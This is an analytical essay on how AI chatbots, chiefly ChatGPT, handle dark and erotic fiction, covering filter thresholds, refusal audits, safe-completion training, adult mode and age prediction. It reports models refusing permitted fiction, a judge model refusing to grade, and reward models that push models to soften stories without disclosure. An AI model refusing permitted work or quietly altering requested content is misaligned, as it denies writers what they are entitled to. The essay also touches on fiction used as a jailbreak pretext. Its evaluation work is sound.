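US copyright law generally protects an author's particular words, not a style. Keverenge suggests that OpenAI wants to avoid more legal trouble while it defends itself against lawsuits from George R.R. Martin and other writers. That is plausible, but a line between living and dead authors doesn't follow copyright exactly, since some books by Hemingway, who died in 1961, are still under copyright in the United States. The line better fits a different concern, that readers might buy an imitation instead of a living writer's next book.

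The October 2025 Spec tells models to respect creators' rights, but its examples are song lyrics and a newspaper paywall, which don't suggest that a model would refuse to imitate King. The change shows that a company's models can become stricter through training or more detailed internal policies while the relevant public text stays much the same.

The restriction affects the novelist only modestly. She can't ask ChatGPT to narrate the father's chapter exactly as a favourite living author would, but she can describe what she likes about that author's writing, such as short sentences or a narrator who withholds his feelings. The father can be as cruel as before. However, a tester who asked for dark stories "in the style of Stephen King" after July 2026 might record refusals and wrongly attribute them to the dark content rather than the request to imitate King.

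### Checking whether the model is stricter than its rules

Users have long complained that ChatGPT refuses what OpenAI's policy permits. The opening post of *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No* shows how hard that claim is to assess. The post cites a tweet of 15 October 2025 in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, mentioned allowing erotica for adults, and reports that ChatGPT, running GPT-5, then said it would never allow explicit content again.

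Neither Altman's announcement nor the chatbot's reply is good evidence about the rules. Altman was describing a plan, but the published Spec still restricted erotica. The chatbot's account of OpenAI's policy was generated text, and a model can be wrong about its own rules. To find a gap between the model's behaviour and the rules, one has to compare what it writes with the text in force that day.

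A gap between the Spec and the models' behaviour is still likely. OpenAI states that its production models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, and that the public version may leave out some details. A refusal that looks mistaken may therefore follow an unpublished detail, which limits what outsiders can prove.

The wave of complaints around 7 October 2025 may have come from a change in the model while the rules on fiction stayed the same. On 3 October, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant to detect signs of mental and emotional distress more accurately. A character's despair or murderous anger can look like the user's own, and some of the complaints were about sentences expressing those feelings. The timing fits, but OpenAI could have changed other things that week, and the update wouldn't explain why a romance about holding hands ran into trouble.

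A proper test would fix the date and the version of the rules, then have several people who know those rules sort the requests before seeing any replies. Suppose they agree that 70 of 100 requests are allowed and ten are forbidden, and disagree about the other 20. The model refuses all ten forbidden requests, 12 of the disputed ones and seven of the allowed ones. A user could report 29 refusals in 100 attempts, but only seven clearly contradict the rules, which is 10% of the allowed requests. The 12 disputed refusals suggest that the rules are unclear, which the company could fix by defining what counts as an artistic context.

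The testers should send each request several times from an adult's account with no saved instructions. They should also repeat the test through OpenAI's API, where the model may be given different instructions. If a model refuses in ChatGPT but complies through the API, the cause is more likely to be a system prompt or filter than the model's weights.

OpenAI has begun to do something similar. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well the company's models follow the Spec. OpenAI has an advantage over outsiders because it knows the unpublished details and can inspect each layer. But the Spec covers many topics, from honesty to conflicting instructions, so a good overall score could hide poor results on fiction. A writer would need separate results for dark and sexual stories, with softened replies counted apart from faithful ones.

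## Deciding when to refuse and counting the errors

Some people have obtained harmful information by presenting a request as fiction, so a company that screens dark fiction has to watch both the share of permitted stories it blocks and the share of harmful requests disguised as fiction that it answers. A model that refused nothing would pass any test that measures only the first rate, even though it would also write a scene in which a character recites a working recipe for a nerve agent.

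### One right block in ten

In a hypothetical case, a chatbot receives 100,000 requests for dark fiction in a month, 500 of which are pretexts. The company's filter catches 90% of the pretexts and wrongly blocks 4% of the other requests. It stops 450 pretexts, misses 50, and blocks 3,980 requests from people who wanted only a story. About one in ten of its 4,430 blocks is correct.

The filter blocks far more ordinary requests than pretexts, even though neither error rate seems alarming, because there are 199 ordinary requests for every pretext. If half the requests were pretexts, 96% of the same filter's blocks would be correct.

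A filter usually gives each text a score, and the company chooses the threshold at which the filter blocks a text. The table shows the effects two other thresholds might have.

| Threshold | Pretexts stopped | Permitted requests blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 350 (70%) | 995 (1%) | 26% |
| Middle | 450 (90%) | 3,980 (4%) | 10% |
| Strict | 480 (96%) | 9,950 (10%) | 5% |

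Moving from the lenient threshold to the middle one stops 100 more pretexts and blocks 2,985 more stories, or about 30 stories for each pretext. The next step blocks 199 more stories for each additional pretext it stops. A step is worthwhile if the harm an average pretext would do outweighs the loss of the stories blocked to stop it.

That harm can be large enough to justify a filter that is usually wrong. If one answered pretext in a thousand led to a death, the middle threshold would prevent about one death every two months and block roughly 9,000 stories for each death prevented. Most people would accept that. But if users mostly use the pretexts to get information they could find in any library, the filter blocks those stories while preventing very little harm.

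The company could run the filter only on requests for dark fiction that involve some technical procedure. If there were 5,000 of these, including all 500 pretexts, then at the same error rates the filter would still stop 450 pretexts but block only 180 honest stories, and 71% of its blocks would be right. In practice the filter would make more mistakes in this group, because an honest scene in a laboratory looks more like a pretext than a family quarrel does. Even if it wrongly blocked 20% of the honest stories, a third of its blocks would be right, and the other 95,000 requests would go through untouched.

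Mistaken refusals are easier to count than missed pretexts. Reviewers can read a sample of blocked requests and soon find the mistaken ones. The 50 missed pretexts are scattered among 95,570 answered requests, so a random sample of 1,000 would more likely than not contain none. A company that found none in such a sample would learn very little. It would do better to sample heavily from requests that scored just below the threshold, and to test the filter with pretexts written by its own staff.

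### What the text would enable

The test for a pretext request, whether the dangerous part would be useful without the story, works better than a filter for dark themes. A bleak novel about a poisoner may pass this test, while a cheerful story about a school chemistry club fails if it contains a working recipe for a poison.

OpenAI moved towards this test in 2025. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), the company's earlier policy on wrongdoing called for a refusal if the user's request sought instructions or closely resembled one that did. Under the newer policy, the decision depends on whether the reply would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act, which OpenAI calls "meaningful facilitation". Step-by-step guidance and troubleshooting can count as meaningful facilitation, but a broad overview of how thieves steal cars doesn't.

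The abusive father's chapter is easy to allow. A reader learns how he justifies himself, and the chapter doesn't make anyone more able to hit a child. He might mention that he keeps his son home from school until the bruises fade, as such a man would in many published novels. A page of accurate advice on misleading a child-protection investigator would be different, because it could help a real abuser who skipped the rest of the chapter. The model could leave out that page without changing the father.

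Under OpenAI's policy, if a user states a clear intention to hurt someone, the model should refuse even general information that the policy would otherwise allow. This exception needs care in fiction. In the father's chapter, a character says he will beat his son again, and a classifier given that sentence without its context could attribute the threat to the novelist.

A persuasive, unrepentant abuser in a story might do harm by making cruelty seem normal to readers, and this concern applies equally to published novels. A company may decide to act on it, but screening for pretexts wouldn't help, because the novelist isn't hiding another request. The test also doesn't replace limits that rest on other grounds, such as the ban on sexual content involving minors.

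### The television scripts

The audit of television scripts mentioned earlier, *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails* (Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues, 2024), shows what happens when a classifier judges fiction by its content. The researchers collected up to three summaries of each of the 1,392 first-season episodes of 100 popular American shows, and replaced most of the names to make the models less likely to recall the episodes. GPT-3.5 wrote two scripts from each summary and GPT-4 wrote one, for a total of 9,927. The researchers then ran these scripts and 81 real ones through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a classifier that scores text for 11 kinds of content, including violence and self-harm.

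The classifier flagged 69% of the real scripts, 18.6% of GPT-3.5's and 17.2% of GPT-4's. It flagged half of the real scripts rated TV-PG, a label for shows that may be unsuitable for younger children. Violence was the main reason for flagging. The shows with the highest shares of flagged GPT-3.5 scripts were *Luke Cage*, *Daredevil*, *Gotham*, *Game of Thrones* and *Arrow*, and four of the five are about superheroes. Viewers learn nothing they could use from a fight between superheroes, so the test of what a text enables would allow nearly all of this violence.

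Length could account for the whole gap in flag rates between real and generated scripts. A full-length script runs to about 11,700 words, while the generated ones averaged under 600 in a pilot test. If every 600-word passage had an independent 18% chance of being flagged, about 98% of full-length scripts would contain at least one flagged passage. This is only a rough comparison, because violent passages cluster in violent shows and a classifier that reads a whole script may not react to one scene. The researchers also ran the classifier 60 times on each real script and 20 times on each generated one. Because it gave varying answers to the same text, the real scripts may have had more chances to be flagged.

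The finding that 96% of shows had at least one flagged GPT-3.5 script is weaker still, since each show had about 66 of them.

In these cases the filter was responsible, because the model had already written the script. At the time, ChatGPT showed the whole reply first, then left it alone, marked it with an orange warning, or removed it and showed a red notice. The endpoint's flag doesn't distinguish a warning from a removal. In Scheffler's account for Penn Engineering, Sorelle Friedler, one of the audit's senior authors, said that 69% of the real scripts "wouldn't make it through the content filters". The data don't fully support that claim, since ChatGPT might have shown some of those scripts with a warning.

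The audit also recorded the models' own behaviour. Some of GPT-4's "scripts" were refusals, and a polite refusal is unlikely to set off a filter for violence. When GPT-4 worked from the longest, scene-by-scene summaries, the classifier flagged its scripts less often than the requests. Mahomed and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 was not writing the episode requested. If they are right, its flag rate was low partly because it softened the content, and a company that judged its model by the filter's flags would have counted that as an improvement.

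OpenAI's classifier flagged violence at a score of about 0.62, sexual content at about 0.53, and instructions for self-harm at only about 0.01. The same score may not mean the same thing in every category, so these thresholds aren't directly comparable. Still, the lowest was for text that could directly help someone hurt themselves, which fits the argument that more severe harms call for lower thresholds.

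OpenAI replaced this version of the classifier within weeks of the audit, so the flag rates the audit found are out of date. Friedler also defended having some filter, because she expected unmoderated models to produce violent and racist language.

An average error rate can also hide a much higher one for some writers. If a filter wrongly blocks 13% of stories about one community and 3% of all others, and stories about that community make up a tenth of the requests, the overall rate is still only 4%. Mahomed and colleagues looked for such differences but had too few episodes to draw a firm conclusion. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024) used a benchmark to measure how often several companies' moderation systems wrongly filter text about different identity groups.

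### Role play, puzzles and a banana

A filter's flags don't show how often a model itself declines harmless fiction. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, tested this with 340 safe prompts that contain alarming words. One type, with 35 prompts, puts a dangerous act inside a role, such as a mage who assassinates people through their dreams. Counting partial refusals, DeepSeek-R1 refused none of these, Llama-3.3 refused 9%, DeepSeek-Coder 43% and Qwen2-VL 57%. (The paper's text gives 57.2% as Qwen2-VL's refusal rate for all safe prompts, but its table shows about 27%. The higher number matches the role-play prompts.)

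These were open-weight models from 2024 and early 2025, and two of them specialise in code or images, so the rates don't describe current chatbots. Comparing the models is more useful. DeepSeek-R1 refused about 4% of the safe prompts and 81% of the unsafe ones. Qwen2-VL refused far more of the safe prompts, but also more of the unsafe ones, about 91%. This difference resembles the effect of changing the threshold in the table, although models can also differ in how well they tell safe requests from unsafe ones.

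The same research shows both possibilities in one model, Llama-2-13B-Chat. One adjustment raised compliance with safe prompts from 87% to 96%, but it also raised compliance with unsafe prompts from 29% to 44%, so it mostly made the model more permissive. A second adjustment raised compliance with safe prompts to 98% and with unsafe prompts only to 32%, so the model got better at telling the two apart. A company should look for this kind of improvement before it argues about thresholds.

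Yuan, Nie and colleagues also built 30 scenarios, many of them fictional, with 20 prompts each. DeepSeek-R1 complied fully with 70% of the prompts over the first five turns, but with only 56% over all 20. The researchers attribute the fall to models drifting away from the scenario. Their procedure probably contributed, because they supplied the scenario at the first turn and afterwards gave the model only the current prompt and up to four of its latest replies. By the last turn, the model may have had little evidence that the request belonged to a story. A novelist whose early chapters no longer fit in the model's context window could have the same problem.

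The scenario test also assumes that a prompt is safe if it is safe within its scenario, though the researchers say that many of the prompts would be unsafe outside it. The assumption holds for dream magic, because no answer could work outside the story. But usable instructions can still do harm when they appear in fiction, so some refusals in this test might be correct if judged by what the text enables someone to do.

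More recently, Claude Fable 5 refused four harmless prompts as cyber content in *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0*. Two asked for puzzles, one for a rule system, and one for a plot that fitted an existing structure. The researchers attribute the blocks to safety filters. The uniform label supports this explanation, since a model that declines a request usually explains why in its own words. If filters did block the prompts, retraining Fable 5 to be less cautious about fiction would not have helped. The benchmark has at least 44 text and code prompts, so the blocks affected up to 9% of them, but these prompts were not chosen to represent ordinary requests for stories.

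A strict cyber filter may be defensible because a serious attack could do great damage. But it also blocks some requests from game designers, who have no reason to expect a refusal when they ask for a puzzle. The filters also affected the grading. Claude Sonnet 5, which scored the results, refused for the same reason to give two of the ratings for another model's puzzle, and the researchers kept the ratings from an older version. An audit that uses a model as a judge should therefore also count the judge's refusals.

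Some refusals in the benchmark had nothing to do with danger. When asked about a player character's childhood fear of bananas, one model replied that it knew of no such game and that an answer would be "just making things up". That would be a sensible response if the question were about a real game, but it is useless to a game designer. The researchers solved the problem by telling the model that its job was to invent. A company that classified refusals only as correct or overcautious safety decisions would have no category for this kind.

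### Judging the reply instead of the request

If the danger lies in the text, a company can train its model on the quality of the text rather than on whether to answer or refuse. OpenAI used this method, which it calls safe completions, for GPT-5 in 2025. Its earlier model o3 was trained mainly on when to refuse. In one example, o3 received two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework compound. It fully answered the neutrally worded request and refused the one that sounded more suspicious, though the answer would have been equally useful to an attacker.

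Safe-completion training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from example replies of three kinds: a full answer, a partial answer that stays general, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests an alternative. In the second, it writes replies to safety-related requests and a reward model gives each reply two scores between 0 and 1. One, s, measures how well the reply keeps to OpenAI's content policy. The other, h, measures how much it helps the user. The reward is

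r = h × s

A reply that seriously breaks the policy gets an s of 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but has a low h, so it earns little. A reply can help directly by doing what the user asked, or indirectly by supporting the user's "underlying well-being and goals" with alternatives or a well-explained refusal.

OpenAI tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, including requests for erotic content. GPT-5 Thinking broke the policy less often than o3, by 9 percentage points on requests with unclear intentions and 10 points on malicious ones. Because those models differ in many ways, OpenAI also trained two smaller models that differed only in safety method. People who compared their replies to 2,000 requests about wrongdoing rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's.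 They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of the comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%.

GPT-5 Thinking's mistakes were also less serious than o3's. On prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7% of its unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. With the invented filter, the harm done by the 50 missed pretexts also depends on what the model then writes. If the model keeps its replies general, the company can use a more lenient filter and block fewer stories.

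The gains in helpfulness matter less to the novelist. In the controlled comparison, they were largest for malicious prompts, at more than one point on a four-point scale, and small for harmless ones. Part of the large gain comes from the scale itself, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score and safety advice a higher one. Someone with a permitted request wants what they asked for, and a better-worded alternative helps them little.

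The method could also replace refusals with softening. The scores in this table are invented.

| Reply to the novelist | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chapter as she asked for it | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A chapter in which the father repents | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| A refusal with an alternative | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Here the safety score is wrong because the reward model has scored the father's views as approval of child abuse. The helpfulness score is also too high for the repentant version, perhaps because the model rates a hopeful ending as good for the novelist. Training would then favour that version. Under the older method, the same error might have led to a refusal, and she would at least have known that something was wrong.

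Correcting either score would solve the problem. If the reward model correctly classified the chapter as breaking no rule, the faithful version would earn 1.0. If it instead lowered the repentant version's helpfulness to 0.4 because the novelist had ruled out remorse, the faithful version would win with 0.6, even though its safety score was still wrong. A developer who uses this method for fiction should therefore make the helpfulness score depend on the user's stated requirements, and penalise changes that the reply doesn't disclose.

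Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI don't report results for fiction, so we can't tell from their research whether this happened in GPT-5. Their tests might have missed it, because a chapter with a repentant father breaks no policy, and a grader who overlooked the novelist's instruction could give it full marks for helpfulness.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a method that keeps the refusal and adds an explanation and constructive alternatives. This helps fiction writers even when the refusal is mistaken, because they can see that the model has declined and decide whether they want an alternative.

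### How writers react to a refusal

When nine blocks in ten are mistaken, most of the people who read a refusal have done nothing wrong. Current models' refusals are rarely worded to allow for this. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and found that most models usually justified their refusals on ethical grounds, often by calling the request wrong. That criticism was often fair because the requests were harmful, but a novelist who got the same reply would be accused of something she hadn't done. In another 2% of cases, a safety filter blocked the request before the model could reply, which left the user with no explanation.

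*Beyond Compliance*, the study of 22 creative writers mentioned earlier, offers some evidence about what they would prefer. Each writer brought three requests from work in progress, and GPT-4o refused them all. In every refusal, it argued that the request was inappropriate for an AI, described what an AI lacks, and suggested three other activities. The researchers varied the tone, and in one version the chatbot asked about the writer's motive before refusing.

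When refused, the writers generally wanted a reason and an alternative, but they disagreed about tone. *Beyond Compliance* reports that those who saw the chatbot as a tool preferred neutral, direct language and felt scolded by opinions about what they should have asked. Those who wanted a collaborator liked encouragement but disliked being called lazy. A few enjoyed the provocation and wanted to prove the chatbot wrong. One writer said they might give up if refused at the start, when ideas are least clear, and another said that being refused help with something they already knew how to do would spoil their enjoyment.

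All of these requests were harmless, so we can learn more from the results about wording than about where the limits on dark fiction should be. A writer who accepts advice to visit a café for inspiration may be much less patient when a chatbot rejects her subject. Still, the disagreement about tone is a reason to keep the standard refusal plain. It should state what is missing, give the actual reason, and not comment on the writer's character.

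The writers also disagreed about the opening question. Some found it helped them understand why they were using AI, but one said they might not have a motive they could put into words. Asking about motive has another weakness for dark fiction, because someone with a pretext can answer as easily as a novelist. Asking about the scene would be more useful. If a character poisons her husband, the chatbot could ask whether the reader needs to know the dose, and most writers could say no without hurting the story.

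## Letting adults choose their settings

A company can let each user choose how dark or explicit a story may be, let businesses that build on its model choose for their customers, or limit some settings to people who show they are adults. OpenAI planned to combine user choice with an age check in ChatGPT's "adult mode", which it announced in October 2025 and shelved five months later without releasing it.

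### What a setting can change

Suppose ChatGPT had a box marked "keep my characters as I describe them". If the novelist ticked it, OpenAI could add a matching line to the hidden system prompt and loosen the output filter for her account. The model's weights would stay the same, so it would follow the new line only as well as its training allowed.

| Who or what decides | Weights | System prompt | Output filter | Published rules |
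|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Unchanged | Gains the user's preferences | Changes only if the company links it to the setting | Unchanged, and they limit the choice |
| The business | Unchanged, unless it picks or tunes another model | Gains the business's instructions | The business can add its own but can't remove the provider's | Unchanged, though the business can be stricter |
| Proof of age | Unchanged | Can differ for adults and minors | Can differ for adults and minors | The company decides which rules apply to each group |

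A company can get around the first column by sending adults to a different model, or by training one model to write differently when the system prompt identifies the user as an adult. Both approaches require new training, which became one of OpenAI's difficulties.

Age is also a poor guide to taste, since many adults want gentle stories. 404 Media's *ChatGPT's Hail Mary* reports that when someone complained to Sam Altman that proving one's age would amount to turning on a "perv-mode", he answered that ChatGPT would write erotica only for users who asked for it.

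### The plan for ChatGPT

OpenAI had been considering the idea since at least May 2024, when the first draft of its Model Spec mentioned exploring erotica and gore "in age-appropriate contexts". In an interview carried by Michigan Public (2024), Joanne Jang, who helped write the draft, ruled out deepfakes but wanted a public conversation about whether OpenAI should always ban erotic text and nude images.

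In October 2025 Altman wrote on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. Critics included the billionaire Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman replied that OpenAI is "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to R-rated films. His staff hadn't known the announcement was coming, and it came hours after OpenAI had introduced a council of experts on wellbeing and AI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation.

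OpenAI missed the December date for adult mode. Shrivastava's *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again* recounts that Altman declared a "code red" that month and told teams to concentrate on the core product. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, then expected a launch in the first quarter of 2026. In early March the company postponed it again, saying it had higher priorities. Android Authority's *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026) took this to mean that the team hadn't run into obstacles, but later reports make that hard to believe.

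By then the plan was for ChatGPT to write erotica but produce no explicit images, audio or video, and a spokesperson described the result as smut rather than pornography, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. This limit would have affected fiction writers very little.

All eight members of OpenAI's wellbeing council objected to the plan when the company briefed them in January. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to get access. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after forming a strong attachment to the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". Some employees worried about compulsive use and a drift towards more extreme material. OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy and also opposed the plan. TechRadar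 reported that the company attributed her dismissal to an allegation of discrimination, which she called "absolutely false".

On 26 March 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had put adult mode on hold indefinitely. Investors thought the commercial benefit was too small to justify the risk to the company's reputation, according to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). OpenAI said there wasn't enough "empirical evidence" about the effects of erotic chats and that it wanted to do long-term research first.

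The technical problems show more about defaults, because a model keeps the habits it learned under an old rule even after the company relaxes that rule. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* relays a report that OpenAI had difficulty training models to write erotica they had previously avoided, and also difficulty removing illegal material such as bestiality and incest. These two problems make each other worse, since training that makes a model readier to write sex between adults can also make it readier to write what remains forbidden. Similarly, one adjustment to Llama-2 raised compliance with both safe and unsafe prompts.

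OpenAI hasn't revived the plan. In September the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica reported in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) that adult mode still had no launch date and that people who asked for erotica still met the usual restrictions. There was no sign of a launch by mid-November. Meanwhile, the company has done more to separate minors from adults. In August it launched a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17, which OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes as having stricter protections on by default. OpenAI got another reason to wait in October, when the attorneys general of eight US states sued it. The lawsuits allege that ChatGPT coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*.

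### Twelve per cent of a hundred million

Adult mode required OpenAI to know which users were adults. In January 2026 it began rolling out a model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. The model uses the account's age, the times of day when its owner is active, patterns of use and the user's stated age, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). When the estimate is uncertain, the system is supposed to treat the user as a minor. An adult wrongly treated as a minor can restore full access with a selfie through Persona, an identity-verification service. The Independent's *ChatGPT will now predict your age* mentions a passport or driving licence as another option.

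The Wall Street Journal reported that the system had at one point classified minors as adults about 12% of the time, and that about 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week. At that rate, ChatGPT would have treated about 12 million minors a week as adults.

The 12% is the share of minors who pass as adults. It gives no indication of how many adults the system mistakes for minors, or how many of the accounts it classifies as adult belong to children. For those figures we also need the number of adults and the error rate for them. Reuters put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million in January, in *OpenAI rolls out age prediction in ChatGPT ahead of Adult Mode release* (2026), which would leave about 700 million adults. If the system wrongly classified 5% of them as minors, an invented rate, the result would be:

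| | Classified as adult | Classified as under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million minors | 12 million | 88 million |
| 700 million adults | 665 million | 35 million |

Fewer than 2% of the accounts classified as adult would belong to minors, but that is still 12 million people. Adults would hold 28% of the accounts in the teen version. OpenAI could demand stronger evidence before treating anyone as an adult. If this halved the share of minors classified as adults to 6% and doubled the share of adults classified as minors to 10%, six million fewer minors would get through each week, and another 35 million adults would have to submit a selfie or an identity document to get their settings back.

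The 12 million is also not an estimate of how many minors would have read erotica, because adult mode was to be opt-in and many of them would never have turned it on. Some of the 100 million had probably given their real age when they signed up, so ChatGPT wouldn't need to guess it. If 40 million had done so and the 12% applied only to the rest, the 12 million would fall to 7.2 million. But the minors who most wanted adult material would have a reason to behave like adults, so the error rate among them could be higher than 12%.

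OpenAI responded that its system met industry standards and that no such system is foolproof. The Financial Times later reported an error rate above 10%. But both figures come from press reports, and an expert quoted in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* pointed out in August that OpenAI had published no error rates.

Vendors' accuracy figures can hide the problem. The Next Web (2026) reports that commercial age-verification systems are between 92 and 97% accurate. If accuracy means the share of all users classified correctly, a system that classified every ChatGPT user as an adult would be 87.5% accurate on the numbers above, even though it would identify no minors. Judging such a system therefore requires two separate error rates: how often it classifies minors as adults, and how often it classifies adults as minors.

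A later test suggests that the problem persists. Testers at Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, sent about 1,000 prompts over a week from accounts registered to adults. The testers mentioned puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually wrote repeatedly that they were 13. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) reports that ChatGPT never moved the accounts to the teen version. The result doesn't give an error rate, and a week may be too short for a system that relies partly on patterns of use over time, but a delay that long would still let a 13-year-old read a lot of erotica. ChatGPT did refuse sexual role play on accounts registered to teenagers, so the failure in this test was in recognising the user's age.

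Age prediction already affects fiction, even without adult mode. OpenAI limits graphic violence, depictions of self-harm, and sexual, romantic or violent role play on accounts it believes belong to minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that adults soon complained of being classified as minors. If the novelist were one of them, she might find her scenes milder than the week before and blame a new model. A tester should check whether ChatGPT is treating the account as a minor's before drawing conclusions about its defaults for adults.

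### Grok, Character.AI and services for fiction

xAI took the permissive course with Grok, which has a "Spicy" mode and looser limits than ChatGPT. Users of X, the social network that Grok is built into, began posting requests for it to undress people in photographs. Many of the pictures showed real women who hadn't consented, and researchers found some that appeared to show minors. The scandal led to bans in some regions and forced xAI to make changes, according to Thubron, in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*, who also links it to the worries of OpenAI's investors.

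A fake nude of a real woman harms her even if she never uses a chatbot. Other people may believe it is real, and her coworkers may see it. A sex scene between two invented adults has no such victim, so the Grok scandal is a weak argument against the text-only mode OpenAI had planned. It is a better argument for excluding real people from the content an adult setting permits, including prose, since a story about a named colleague can also be used to humiliate her.

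Another of Grok's failings matters more for text. Common Sense Media (2026) found in January that Grok was poor at identifying users under 18 and often produced sexual and violent material. A permissive setting for adults, in any medium, depends on a check that reliably keeps children out.

Character.AI barred minors from chat, its main activity, instead of writing a second set of rules for them. In the autumn of 2025 it limited users under 18 to two hours of chat a day, then reduced the limit in steps to zero by 25 November. With no teenagers in the chats, the company could in principle set its defaults for adults alone. But it still has to identify the teenagers, which it planned to do with its own age model and outside technology. Teenagers who were using the chats to write harmless adventures lose those too.

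Adults can also choose services built for fiction. In 2024 NovelAI, which gained some of AI Dungeon's players, released Erato, a version of Meta's Llama 3 trained further, largely on fiction. Sudowrite introduced its own fiction model, Muse, in 2025. These companies changed the models' weights, which a setting in ChatGPT would not do. That gives them a better chance of removing stock prose and unwanted remorse, but only a test like the two rounds described earlier could show whether they have.

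### Freedom, dependence and privacy

Altman's comparison with R-rated films has some force. Adults can buy erotic novels without explaining themselves, and a company that refuses to write one is restricting what they may read for pleasure. With an opt-in, nobody else has to see the material. The opt-in would also spare a writer from guessing whether her scene counts as art, which OpenAI's rules currently leave unclear.

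But unlike a film, which is finished before anyone watches it, a chatbot responds to each message and can keep going for as long as the user likes. That is why OpenAI's staff worried about escalation and its advisers about attachment. The danger seems greatest when the user is a character in the story and the chatbot plays a lover who is always available. Asking for one explicit chapter about two other people, as a novelist might, is closer to ordinary writing. A company could therefore permit explicit prose before explicit role play, and study the effects of each. The line wouldn't be perfectly clear, since people also become absorbed in stories about invented couples, but it would address the council's main objection better than treating all erotica alike.

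The council also objected that minors would get in. The company can keep more of them out by checking documents instead of guessing age from behaviour, but then every adult who wants dark or erotic fiction has to identify herself. Some adults whom ChatGPT wrongly placed in the teen version already felt that having to prove their age invaded their privacy. The loss of privacy is greater for someone who writes about sex, because a leak could connect her name to drafts she never meant to publish. A verification service that passed on only "adult" or "not adult", and then deleted the user's selfie, would reduce this risk. Guessing from behaviour avoids the documents but requires the company to analyse how everybody uses the product, including people who never wanted erotica.

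US law doesn't settle the matter. Georgetown Law research cited by The Next Web found that only seven of the 50 states had laws explicitly dealing with age checks for text-based adult content.

### Would people stop jailbreaking?

Letting adults opt in to erotica should remove one reason to jailbreak a chatbot. The most used of the famous jailbreak prompts in WildChat had a name that advertised erotica, and an adult who can turn it on in the settings has little need for such a prompt. People who jailbreak for fun would look for another limit to get around. People who use fiction as a pretext for dangerous requests would be unaffected, because no adult setting should permit a working recipe for a nerve agent. Some minors would try to trick the age check instead of the model, and some adults who didn't want to show their faces might do the same.

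OpenAI never launched adult mode, so researchers can't compare how ChatGPT users behaved before and after it. If the company revives the plan, it could run an experiment in which half of the verified adults who ask for the setting get it immediately and the other half get it three months later, then compare what the two groups do in the meantime.

Once the company permits erotica, an elaborate prompt for it no longer counts as a jailbreak, so the number of jailbreaks would fall even if users typed exactly the same prompts as before. A fairer measure would count elaborate prompts in both groups, whatever they ask for, and separately count attempts to obtain material that neither group may have. A fall in elaborate prompts would show that the opt-in had made workarounds less necessary, while a rise in attempts to obtain forbidden material would support the worry of OpenAI's staff that users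 would move on to more extreme material.

### What permission wouldn't fix

Adult mode would have barely helped the novelist. OpenAI's rules already allow her chapter, which contains no sex. If ChatGPT makes the father repent because its training rewarded hopeful or familiar endings, permission to write erotica wouldn't change that tendency.

Erotica itself would have the same problem. A writer might ask for an affair between two people who despise each other and feel no guilt afterwards. With the setting on, the model could write the sex explicitly but still soften the story by having them talk through their feelings the next morning. It could also describe every encounter with the same few stock phrases.

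Some of this could change if the company trained a new model for adults on explicit fiction by many authors and had raters judge each story against the request. The improvement would come from the examples and ratings, so the company could use the same methods for stories without sex. It could also offer separate controls for explicit detail, gore and moral commentary. Only the first two would need proof of age, since the examples OpenAI gives of material it limits for teenagers do not include stories in which a father never apologises.
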